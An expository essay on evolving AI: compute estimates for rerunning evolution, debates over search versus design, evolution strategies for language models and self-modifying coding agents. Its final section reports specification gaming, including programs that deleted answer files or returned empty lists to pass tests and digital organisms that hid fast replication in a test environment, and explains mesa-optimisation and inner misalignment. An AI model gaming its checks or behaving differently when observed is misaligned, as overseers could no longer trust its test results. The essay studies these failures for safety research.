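Evolution needed so much computation partly because selection passes on very little information at a time. Suppose a parent has 1,024 offspring and only the best one reproduces. Picking one out of 1,024 takes ten yes-or-no answers, because 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024, so selection adds at most ten bits of information to the lineage in that generation. Testing a million offspring, nearly a thousand times as many, would only raise the limit to about twenty bits.

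The real gain is usually smaller. Some offspring die by accident, regardless of their genomes, and part of the selection in every generation only removes new mutations that damage what earlier generations achieved.

The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, or six billion bits. If every bit had to be right, a lineage that gained ten bits a generation would need 600 million generations. Much of the genome probably doesn't need to be exact, so this estimate is too high, but it shows how slow the process is.

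Recombination, the mixing of genes from two parents, can make evolution much faster. Shulman and Bostrom cite a calculation by the physicist David MacKay, who compared populations with and without recombination in a simple model. Each position in the genome is either right or wrong, and fitness is the number of right positions. If the better half of the population reproduces in each generation, a population without recombination gains about one bit per generation, while one with recombination can gain on the order of √*G* bits, where *G* is the length of the genome in bits.

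A small example shows where the square root comes from. In a thousand random genomes with 10,000 positions each, an average of 5,000 positions per genome are right, with a standard deviation of √10,000 / 2 = 50. The better half of the population averages about 40 more right positions than the whole. If the survivors only clone themselves, selection can't do better than the best starting genome, which probably has about 5,160 positions right. Further progress then requires helpful mutations. If the survivors interbreed, their offspring combine right positions from different parents. Some offspring are better than either parent, the spread is largely restored, and selection can make another gain of similar size.

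For a genome of six billion bits, √*G* is about 77,000, so the time needed falls from billions of generations to roughly a hundred thousand. This is a best case, because real genes affect one another, and combining two good designs that work in different ways may produce something worse than either. MacKay's result also changes the number of generations without changing the computation needed to test each individual. A faithful simulation of our ancestors would already include the benefit, because they reproduced sexually for much of their history.

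### What would make a rerun cheaper

An engineer trying to breed intelligence would skip parts of natural history and could select for intelligence directly. Cells had to evolve the chemistry to store and use energy, but computers run on electricity. Natural selection also favored anything that helped an animal leave descendants, including a better immune system, and it often did not favor intelligence. A larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and an animal that will probably be eaten within a month has little time to benefit from learning.

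Shulman and Bostrom list other kinds of waste. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can get stuck with a design that no small change will improve. A programmer could notice this and change the balance between refining good designs and exploring new ones, or set a smooth series of increasingly difficult tests. Tests could also be shorter than a lifetime if a few well-chosen problems reveal as much about a brain. Cotra adds that engineers could use smaller populations and less noisy measures of fitness.

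Shulman and Bostrom expect all this to reduce the computation by many orders of magnitude but find no basis for saying whether that means 5, 10 or 25. Taking 5 orders off Cotra's total leaves 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP, which the largest known run would reach in about 13 years if its size grew fivefold each year. Taking off 10 leaves 10<sup>31</sup>, which would take about six years of the same growth. Taking off 25 leaves 10<sup>16</sup>, which a laptop could finish in a few hours. A reduction that large is believable only if it is taken from the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range.

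Starting from a known design would also reduce the computation needed. If engineers already had a simulated brain comparable to that of the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, they would have to rerun only the six million years since then. Simulating ten million individuals for that long, each with a brain that performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, would use about 2 × 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP. That is 50,000 times less than Cotra's figure but still four billion times the largest known training run. The saving is not larger because each of these brains takes as much computation as the brains of a hundred billion worms. Engineers who could build an ape's brain from scratch would also probably know enough about brains to have better options than evolution.

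### What would make it dearer

Both estimates leave out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. In Cotra's calculation each worm's brain uses 10,000 FLOP per second, so an environment that needed more than that per worm would take more computation than the brains. A modern games console performs about 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per second. If each worm had its own environment of the quality a console can produce, the environments would take a billion times as much computation as the brains.

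Simulated worms could share one environment, which wouldn't need detailed graphics. Shulman and Bostrom expect that an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would breed intelligence more efficiently than a close imitation of nature. A sceptic might insist that general intelligence can evolve only in surroundings as rich as our ancestors had. If that meant simulating physics down to the smallest particles, it would take an infeasible amount of computation. Evolving physical robots would avoid the simulation, but they would have to live and reproduce at real-world speed and might need millions of years.

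Other omissions could matter. Cotra mentions the evolution of the cells that came before true neurons, and notes that for the earliest animals, which had very few neurons, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. The observation selection effect also prevents us from ruling out that human intelligence took rare luck. If it did, one rerun would probably fail, and the programmers would need many.

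The estimate of 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP is worth little as a prediction because so many unknown factors could raise or lower it. It does support the narrower conclusion that simply repeating evolution is far out of reach, and that the evolutionary route depends on shortcuts whose savings nobody has measured.

### Byrnes's case for design

If shortcuts are essential, engineers might take the largest one and skip the evolutionary search. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that they will. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones.

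Byrnes rejects the view that people will create AGI by writing an outer algorithm that automatically searches for an inner algorithm, as natural selection searched for the human brain. In this view, the search would do most of the design, so nobody would understand how the inner algorithm learns. The inner algorithm would be the complete AGI, able to keep acquiring knowledge after the search ended, just as a person can learn chemistry without further evolution.

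He prefers to compare the human genome to the code that engineers write for a learning system, evolution to the engineers' work, and a person's lifetime of learning to the system's training.

Part of Byrnes's case comes from the history of technology. The builders of the first aeroplanes and of machines with flapping wings studied birds and corrected their prototypes, rather than evolving their designs. People had also invented and programmed every well-known learning algorithm in AI. Byrnes's explanation is that automated search suits programs that take little computing power to run but are too complicated for anyone to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. A learning algorithm, by contrast, rests on fairly simple principles but may have to run for weeks on a supercomputer before anyone can tell how good it is.

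Selection also yields little information, and each trial could be slow. A child needs years to understand the world, and Byrnes guesses that an early AGI algorithm starting from nothing would need at least weeks or months per trial. A company that ran 1,024 month-long trials at once and kept only the best would gain at most ten bits of information a month, or 120 bits a year. That is enough to tune the settings of an algorithm that people have designed, but hardly enough to invent one that nobody would have thought of. Programmers would also study each failure and fix what they could, rather than leave the search to run unaided for decades.

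Byrnes considers a more promising route, in which the search produces an inner algorithm that already knows a great deal and can keep learning. He sees two difficulties. The more the inner algorithm knows at the start, the less pressure there is on it to become good at learning. The developers would also be solving the central problem of AGI twice, once in the outer algorithm they wrote and again in the inner one the search had to find. He expects that they would instead leave the outer algorithm running while people use the system.

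Finally, Byrnes expects that an AGI found by blind search could run orders of magnitude slower than one that people had designed with the same algorithm. Suppose a neural network that mostly multiplies matrices needs to sort a list, and its designers did not foresee this. The search may find a way to sort by multiplying matrices, but that method will be much slower than ordinary sorting code.

### Replies to Byrnes

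Readers of the essay objected to nearly every step. One pointed to work by Co-Reyes and colleagues in which an evolutionary search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method in which a program learns from the difference between successive predictions. Byrnes replied that the search had supplied at most 104 bits. People had written everything else, probably thousands of lines of code, and had deliberately made the search space wide enough to include known methods. His reply answers the example well but gives no reason why later searches must stay so small.

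Another reader thought the comparison with flight was misleading because flying machines were developed without automated search, whereas machine learning already relies on it heavily. The reader argued that the algorithms found by training had improved enormously, while the training methods, or outer algorithms, had changed rather little. Byrnes partly agreed, but noted that there had also been important inventions in the outer algorithms, such as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

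The most damaging objection concerns GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 could often perform a new task after being given a few examples in its prompt. No programmer had written a procedure for learning from those examples; the ability came from training. Two commenters argued that this was a learning algorithm discovered by automated search, which Byrnes had said had never happened. He added a note to the essay admitting that GPT-3 could be described this way, but doubted that this type of learning would be enough for AGI by itself, mainly because GPT-3 could work with only a limited amount of text at once and could not keep extending its knowledge without further training.

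Slow progress in searching for learning algorithms had persuaded one of those critics that the approach would take about 10<sup>33</sup> operations instead of 10<sup>28</sup>, but not that it would fail. The higher figure is still a hundred million times lower than the evolution anchor. The critic also expected the loss of speed at run time to be well under tenfold, since engineers can choose a type of network that suits their hardware and let the search find efficient uses for it.

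Byrnes and his critics disagree less than their argument suggests. Neither side expects anyone to repeat 600 million years of natural selection. Byrnes thinks automated searches will probably contribute to AGI and allows that only a few more of them might be needed. His critics agree that people will write the outer algorithm. In practice that algorithm is usually gradient descent, which calculates a small improvement to every weight at once and so avoids the limit on how much can be learned through selection in a generation. The two sides still disagree about how much of the learning ability people will design and how much training will produce.

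### Suffering in the simulation

A faithful rerun also faces a moral objection. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that nature's experiments, with all their pain, would never get past an ethics committee, and that people should not needlessly repeat them inside computers. He calls serious mistreatment of conscious minds within a computer "mind crime", and thinks it is especially hard to avoid if people breed human-like intelligence by anything resembling biological evolution. Selection discards most of the candidates it creates, so if they can suffer, the breeder makes them suffer and then deletes most of them.

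A rerun of evolution on the scale of Cotra's estimate would have 10<sup>21</sup> worm-like creatures alive at any one time. Even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that simulated animals of this kind can feel pain, the expected number of victims at any moment would be 10<sup>15</sup>. Many philosophers distrust this kind of reasoning, because a large enough number can make any remote possibility seem decisive.

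The concern assumes that a computer program can be conscious. Chalmers has argued that it can, because a system with the same detailed organisation as a conscious brain would have the same experiences, whatever it is made of. The philosopher John Searle denied that simulation is enough, and pointed out that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. Supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the physical structure of a system, hold that an ordinary digital computer has almost no consciousness, whatever program it runs. If they are right, a rerun would harm no one, but no experiment has settled the question.

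If programs can be conscious, evolved programs might suffer when they have something like nervous systems and selection gives them something like pain, which in animals is a useful warning of damage. An evolutionary algorithm that scores bus timetables doesn't raise this concern, because it simulates no brain. Engineers might find a signal that warns of damage without feeling bad, but no one knows how to check that they have succeeded.

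Some philosophers conclude that people should avoid the risk altogether. In 2021 Thomas Metzinger proposed a ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. A less drastic answer is to breed with the abstract problems and short tests that Shulman and Bostrom describe, instead of simulating whole lives in a dangerous world. This would reduce both the computation and the possible suffering. Starting from an ape-like brain would also spare the worms and insects, which are by far the most numerous animals in the two estimates. But the remaining creatures would be the ones most likely to feel pain, and towards the end of the run they would be almost human.

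## How programs and AI models are bred today

Programmers have bred programs since the 1950s, on a far smaller scale than a rerun of natural evolution. They usually work with populations of tens to thousands and choose the score used for selection. Much of the field's history has been a search for mutations that don't ruin the program or model they change.

### Random changes to programs

In 1958 Richard Friedberg of IBM tried to make a computer learn to program itself. His simulated machine ran programs of 64 instructions, while a second routine altered instructions at random and favoured those that had been present in successful runs. The tasks were very simple, such as moving one bit from one place to another. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote three years later that the method took about a thousand times longer than pure chance. A program with one wrong instruction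 usually fails as completely as one with sixty, so the results give almost no guidance until the program is right.

In 1966 Lawrence Fogel, Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh described experiments in evolving finite-state machines. A finite-state machine has a few internal states and moves between them as it reads symbols, producing an output each time. A mutation might add a state or redirect one of the moves, but the mutant would still make predictions, somewhat better or worse than its parent's. Fogel considered prediction central to intelligence, so he scored the machines on guessing the next symbol in a sequence. When the sequence marked which whole numbers are prime, evolution produced a machine that always answered "not prime", which is right more often as the numbers grow.

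John Holland's 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* presented a theory of crossover, the swapping of tails described earlier with five-bit strings. Holland argued that short stretches of genome that raise the score spread through the population, and that crossover combines good stretches from different individuals. Engineers still use his genetic algorithms, mostly where someone has already decided what the genome describes. In *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, Erden (2025) considers their main limit to be that they are excellent at tuning a predefined structure but, with few exceptions, can't generate a new one. The exceptions use indirect encodings, in which the genome holds rules for growing a structure instead of a list of its parts. None of this early work bred a program that could learn a wide range of tasks.

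### Random changes to weights

Neural networks are easier to mutate, because a small change to one weight usually changes the output slightly instead of breaking the network. Breeding them is called neuroevolution. In some versions, the genome describes the connections as well as the weights. NEAT, a method that Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002, starts with very small networks and lets mutation add neurons and connections. As with Hintze's bus timetables, an outside program does the copying.

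The method that now matters most for large models is the evolution strategy, which Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed in Germany in the 1960s and 1970s. A common modern version repeats four steps:

1. Make *N* copies of the current weights. To each copy, add a different list of random numbers *ε*, multiplied by a small number *σ*.
2. Run every copy on the task and record its score *F*.
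3. Multiply each list of random numbers by the score of the copy that received it, and combine the results:

*g* = (*F*<sub>1</sub>*ε*<sub>1</sub> + *F*<sub>2</sub>*ε*<sub>2</sub> + … + *F*<sub>N</sub>*ε*<sub>N</sub>) / (*Nσ*)

4. Move the original weights a small step in the direction *g*, and discard the copies.

The result *g* is an estimate of the gradient, the list of derivatives that gives how fast the score rises as each weight increases. Suppose that a network has only two weights, both at zero, and that the score rises by 3 for each unit of the first weight and by 1 for each unit of the second. The true gradient is then (3, 1), but the program can see only scores. With *σ* = 0.1 and four copies, one round might look like this. (The random numbers normally come from a bell curve. Using only +1 and −1 keeps the arithmetic simple.)

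| Random numbers *ε* | Score *F* | *F* × *ε* |
|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | 0.4 | (0.4, 0.4) |
| (+1, −1) | 0.2 | (0.2, −0.2) |
| (−1, +1) | −0.2 | (0.2, −0.2) |
| (−1, −1) | −0.4 | (0.4, 0.4) |

The last column adds up to (1.2, 0.4). Dividing by *Nσ* = 0.4 gives (3, 1), which is the true gradient. The first copy alone would have given (4, 4), because you can't tell from a single score which of the two changes helped. It takes more copies to separate the effects of the weights, and large models have billions of them.

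Evolution strategies are an unusual kind of breeding because no individual survives into the next generation, and even the worst copies contribute to the update, which moves away from their random changes. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves that the expected update approaches the ordinary gradient as a network grows, provided that the random changes shrink fast enough. Under those conditions, an evolution strategy amounts to gradient descent with a noisier estimate of the gradient.

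### Why gradient descent displaced evolution

Backpropagation calculates the gradient exactly. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. If the input is 2 and the weights are 3 and 5, the first step gives 6 and the second gives 30. Backpropagation starts at the output and works backwards. Adding 1 to the second weight would raise the output by 6. Adding 1 to the first weight would raise the intermediate number by 2, which the second weight multiplies by 5, so the output would rise by 10. A single backward pass reuses intermediate results in this way to find the derivative for every weight. This pass takes roughly twice as much computation as running the network forwards, so calculating the gradient takes about as much as three forward runs.

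Random perturbation is far less efficient than backpropagation. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate the error in the estimated gradient for a matrix of *m* × *n* weights when the score changes almost linearly. With *N* random directions, the average squared error is (*mn* + 1)/*N* times the squared length of the true gradient. A language model with eight billion weights can have many matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, each with about 16.8 million entries. For one such matrix, it takes about 16.8 million directions to reduce the typical error to the size of the gradient itself. If each direction needs two evaluations, the total is about 34 million, compared with three for backpropagation.

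Evolution strategies remained useful where backpropagation is hard to apply. Backpropagation needs memory for intermediate results and a smooth path of calculation from weights to score, which a game that gives only a final score may not provide. In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI showed that evolution strategies could perform comparably to reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, on simulated robots and video games. The method was also easy to run across many computers. Each machine could regenerate the others' random numbers from a shared starting value, so the machines had to exchange only scores. But these networks had at most a few million weights, and many researchers assumed that the method would not work with billions.

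### The return of evolution strategies

In September 2025, Qiu, Gan and colleagues reported in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* that they had fine-tuned all the weights of language models with up to eight billion parameters, using only 30 perturbed copies in each round. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already has broad abilities. In the task, Countdown, the model must write an arithmetic expression that reaches a target. From 100, 50, 6 and 3, for example, it can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared their method with two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes the better-than-average ones more likely.

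| Model | Before | Best of PPO and GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

The evolution strategy used the same settings for every model, while the reinforcement learning methods had a separate search for good settings each time.

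With 30 directions and seven billion weights, the error formula gives a squared error more than 200 million times the squared length of the gradient, so each step points almost entirely in a random direction. Fine-tuning likely still works because most random directions do little harm to a model that has already been trained, an advantage that an untrained network lacks. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites evidence that the score in fine-tuning curves sharply along only a small number of directions. Noise in the other directions hardly affects the score, and the small useful component of each step adds up over many steps.

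Later work was less favourable to evolution strategies. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) used the code of Qiu and colleagues with a different implementation of GRPO. The evolution strategy scored within three or four percentage points of GRPO, but below it in every comparison except one, on a set of school mathematics problems. It also damaged abilities that the models had before fine-tuning. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that suitable settings can prevent such damage, and attributes the earlier result to overfitting, in which a model becomes too closely adapted to its training examples. It also describes the method's practical value as unclear. The large advantage in the first results was probably due partly to how well the competing methods had been set up.

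The clearest progress has been in speed. Giving every copy its own random number for each weight requires moving enormous amounts of data. Sarkar and colleagues' method, EGGROLL, can instead draw one random number for each row and each column of a matrix, and change each weight by the product of its row's and column's numbers. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix then needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. This made training with large populations about a hundred times faster for models with a billion weights. According to Kaya and Hashemi, the shortcut adds only about 0.1% to the variance of the estimate at that size. It can also bias the direction of the update, and they constructed an example in which the average update moves the weights away from the best point. The bias disappears when the score is a quadratic function of the weights.

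After 12 hours of training with EGGROLL on 32 graphics processors (GPUs), a 14-billion-parameter model improved from 13% to 30% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. GRPO needed too much memory for that hardware, so there was no GRPO result for comparison. In September 2026 Kaya and Hashemi halved the number of evaluations per direction by comparing each copy with the average of the others instead of with a mirror-image copy. In the same training time, their version scored 14.1 percentage points higher than EGGROLL on school mathematics problems with an eight-billion-parameter model. It was significantly better in 11 of 14 settings and significantly worse in none.

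Sarkar and colleagues also trained a language model from scratch by evolution, which is a much better test of whether evolution could replace gradient descent. The network was small, with six layers, and predicted text one character at a time. With 1,048,576 perturbed copies, it reached 3.40 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error, compared with 3.58 for a transformer of similar dimensions trained by backpropagation, but it needed about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The comparison somewhat favors evolution, because the transformer was trained with plain gradient descent, not the improved versions that developers normally use for language models.

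Evolution strategies are most attractive when a score exists but its gradient is hard to get. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) applies one to a score that depends on how a model's answer to a question matches its separate answer to a question about its own knowledge. Ordinary training on individual examples works poorly with such a score, but an evolution strategy needs only the final number.

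### Language models that write the mutations

Friedberg struggled because nearly all random changes to a program are harmful. A language model trained on large amounts of human code can propose changes that at least make sense. Joel Lehman and colleagues used one as a mutation operator in a 2022 paper, *Evolution through Large Models*, and later systems work the same way. The model reads a program and writes a variant, a test scores the variant, and the better variants become the starting point for more.

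The best-known system for evolving programs is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that scores each new version. Gemini language models read earlier programs with their scores and propose edits, and a database keeps promising results for later rounds. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 49 that Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied repeatedly. Google DeepMind also reported that faster code found by AlphaEvolve had cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The person who writes the evaluator sets the selection criterion, and the method works only on problems where a program can check the answers.

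The genome can also be plain text. In prompt evolution, a language model rewrites the instructions given to another model, and selection keeps the instructions that lead to correct answers most often. The second model's weights stay the same, so each trial only requires asking it a set of questions.

Model merging makes a new model from existing ones without retraining them. Takuya Akiba and colleagues at the company Sakana AI used evolution to decide how much of each parent's weights to mix into each layer. In another version, evolution chose which layers to use and in what order. They combined a Japanese language model with English-language mathematics models, and the resulting model solved mathematics problems in Japanese better than any of its parents. The search is manageable because it varies a modest number of mixing proportions instead of billions of weights.

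### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that applies this approach to coding agents. A coding agent is a language model together with a program that lets it read, write and run code. The system breeds that program and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are hardly ever possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

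The process starts with one simple agent in an archive and repeats these steps:

1. **Parent choice.** The system picks an agent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few working offspring.
2. **Self-modification.** A separate language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent then makes this change to a copy of its own code.
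3. **Benchmark test.** The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the strongest agents get another 140.
4. **Archiving.** Every agent that can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The second step resembles Turing's experimenter, who traces the cause of a weakness before changing the machine.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

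*w* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(*a* − 0.5)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + *n*),

where *a* is the share of tasks the agent solves and *n* is its number of working offspring. An archive of three agents might look like this:

| Agent | Score *a* | Offspring *n* | Weight *w* | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 41% |
| Second | 30% | 0 | 0.119 | 49% |
| Third | 20% | 1 | 0.024 | 10% |

The 30% agent is slightly more likely to be chosen than the 50% agent because no new agents have been built from it yet. This prevents one successful lineage from taking over the search.

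In the main experiment, the system made 80 new agents, and about half of them could still edit code. Zhang and colleagues compared the system with three simpler versions on two programming benchmarks: SWE-bench, which uses real problems from software projects, and Polyglot, which has exercises in several languages.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
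| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always choosing the best parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest agent kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |

These scores come from subsets of each benchmark. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The archive made the biggest difference. Two agents in the lineage that led to the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have abandoned that lineage. Self-modification also helped, because agents that had already improved were better than the starting agent at making the next improvement.

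The changes were ordinary software engineering. The agents gained tools for viewing part of a file and replacing a piece of text, and began to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. Some of the improvement carried over to other language models. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best of the bred agents solved 59.5%. On Polyglot, however, the bred agent's advantage over the starting agent was little more than one percentage point after switching to other models, so some of the changes selected there evidently suited one particular model.

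A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the simpler versions cost about $10,000. The best openly available human-designed agent that the benchmark's maintainers had checked solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks, so breeding roughly matched human engineering but did not surpass it.

People chose the benchmarks and wrote the rules for the archive and for choosing parents, and the agents could not change those rules. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry therefore treats the system as controlled breeding, though Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think such systems are moving closer to an ecosystem scenario.

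### Later self-modifying systems

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which estimates an agent's promise as a parent from the performance of its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. It uses the clade because an agent's own skill at programming tasks may not predict how well its descendants will perform. Another system, Live-SWE-Agent, removes the separate breeding stage and lets an agent alter its own tools while working on a problem.

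Hyperagents, from 2026, leave the most open to change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent's code can evolve, but part of the procedure for improving it is fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents make that procedure editable too and have improved performance in several fields. This could lead to better search methods, but it also leaves people fewer fixed parts through which to control the process, although they still choose the tests.

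### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

Jeff Clune, one of the senior researchers behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, made the fullest case for an evolutionary route to general AI in 2019. He contrasted two approaches. In the first, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and eventually assemble them. Clune thought there might be hundreds of blocks and that getting them to work together would be extraordinarily difficult. In the second, researchers build an AI-generating algorithm, a system that starts simply and produces general AI largely by itself. It would need three abilities:

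- **Inventing network architectures**, so that people do not have to design them.
- **Inventing learning algorithms**, so that the resulting systems learn quickly from experience.
- **Generating training environments** that are neither too easy nor too hard and keep presenting new problems.

Clune's main historical argument is that learned solutions have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones in machine learning once there was enough computing power. Image-recognition programs, for instance, once relied on visual features designed by people and now learn their own. He expects the same to happen to architectures and learning algorithms. He also cites natural evolution as proof that an evolutionary process can produce general intelligence, though this argument is open to an objection based on the observation selection effect.

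The third ability is the most distinctive part of the proposal. POET, a system that Clune and others introduced in 2019, bred obstacle courses together with simulated two-legged walkers, which it trained with an evolution strategy. A new course entered the population only if it was neither trivial nor impossible for the current walkers, and walkers could transfer between courses. On intermediate courses, some walkers learned skills that nobody would have known to teach, and these let them cross difficult terrain. Walkers trained directly on that terrain with the same method could not master it.

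But POET's environments differed only in their gaps, stumps and rough ground. An AI-generating algorithm would need an open-ended supply of worlds rich enough to reward general intelligence. Clune accepts that the approach needs an enormous amount of computation, but hopes that progress on all three abilities will reduce it. Byrnes's objection that trials are slow also applies to any search for learning algorithms.

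### What selection contributed

Selection supplied very little information in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Choosing one parent from an archive of at most about 80 agents adds at most about six bits, so 80 such choices add at most roughly 500. The test records that the language model read contributed more, but nearly all the knowledge of how to write working code came from the models, which had been trained by gradient descent on human-written text and programs. AlphaEvolve depends on its language models in the same way. Selection determined which proposals were kept and was good at finding combinations that people had missed, but the proposals were worth testing only because of that earlier training.

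Evolution strategies change a model's own weights, but their successes with large models have all been in fine-tuning. The one language model that Sarkar and colleagues evolved from scratch was tiny and predicted text one character at a time. None of these systems has produced general intelligence from scratch, and they give little reason to think that evolution could do so with less compute than gradient descent. They support a more modest use of evolution, in which selection refines candidates generated by trained models.

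The distinction would become less clear if bred changes improved the training of the models themselves. Zhang and colleagues envisage agents that rewrite their own training scripts and train new models, but left this for future work because of the computation required. AlphaEvolve took a small step in that direction by using code proposed by Gemini models to cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

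## Why breeding for good behaviour can produce the wrong goals

People who choose how candidates are scored in a breeder scenario have less control than they seem to, because the score depends on what a candidate does during the test, not why it does it. If two candidates behave identically in every test, selection can't favour one over the other, even if they would behave very differently elsewhere.

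*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an agent that learns to navigate mazes. The agent earns a point for reaching a door, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red. An agent that heads for doors and one that heads for anything red will both get perfect scores in training. In a maze with a blue door and other red objects, the door-seeking agent still reaches the door, but the red-seeking agent navigates competently to a red object instead.

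Gradient descent has the same limitation, although it adjusts every weight directly. It corrects the network's errors on the training examples, so it has nothing to correct in a network that makes none, whichever rule that network follows.

Müller and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "phenotypic", after "phenotype", the biological term for an organism's outward traits. They expect it to be the only kind available for increasingly complex evolvable AI. Inspecting the AI's inner workings would help, but Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, point out that the usual methods need a lot of manual analysis and suit particular network designs. If a search produced a new design, people might have to work out how it functions from scratch, as neuroscientists are still doing with the brain.

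### Cases from digital evolution

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of experiments that surprised the people running them. Several concern GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolution and scores each version by the number of tests it passes. The tests for one sorting program checked whether its output was in order. GenProg evolved a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another experiment, the scoring system compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring system then gave perfect marks to it and the rest of the population.

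A subtler case comes from an experiment in which simulated agents had to learn which objects were edible and which were poisonous. The experimenters changed the answer at random every generation so that evolution could not build it in. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what the agents could sense. Food and poison had always alternated, so an agent could eat correctly by reversing whatever had last brought a reward. By score alone, these agents looked like excellent learners. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

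Charles Ofria's experiment is the most relevant to safety. He was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates, and wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, put the mutant in a separate test environment and measured how fast it copied itself. If it was faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received them. They passed the test by appearing not to replicate, and then replicated quickly in the main environment.

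He next gave the test environment the same random inputs as the main one, so that the organisms could no longer tell the two apart. This helped, but replication rates still rose. Performing certain computational tasks made the organisms replicate faster, and some now performed them only part of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow during the test and, if it passed, could then replicate faster than its ancestors. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

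These organisms were short programs with no concept of a test. Only mutants that happened to stop on the test inputs survived. The evolutionary biologist Rainey (2023) retells the case as a warning about self-replicating AI, but stresses how different such organisms are from current AI systems.

Selection can also favour traits that nobody scored. Programs bred over many generations often fill up with code that does nothing. A random change to such a program will probably hit the useless code, so its offspring are more likely to keep their parent's score. In one experiment, researchers let the mutation rate itself evolve, hoping for better results. Most mutations are harmful in the short run, so the rate fell to zero and improvement stopped.

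The collection isn't evidence of how common such failures are, since its organisers asked for surprising stories and chose the best of 90 submissions. They do think the most frequent surprise in the field is probably a mismatch between what people meant to select and what they selected. Such a mismatch isn't always harmful. When Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light, many spun their way there instead of steering. Far more genomes produce spinning than careful steering, so the search was likely to find spinning first. Spinning also worked better at high speed and was less affected by differences between individual robots.

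### Human desires and reproduction

None of these programs clearly had a goal. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between what a designer has optimised a system to do and what the system itself optimises for. A bottle cap keeps water in because somebody designed it to, but it isn't trying to do anything. They call a system an optimiser only if it internally searches possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it.

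Training or breeding might produce such a system. Hubinger and colleagues then call the outer process the base optimiser and its product a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below". This creates two places where goals can go wrong:

- **Outer alignment** means that the score matches what people want. GenProg's tests for sorted output failed here.
- **Inner alignment** means that the system's own objective matches the score. An agent that searches for red things when the score rewards doors fails here.

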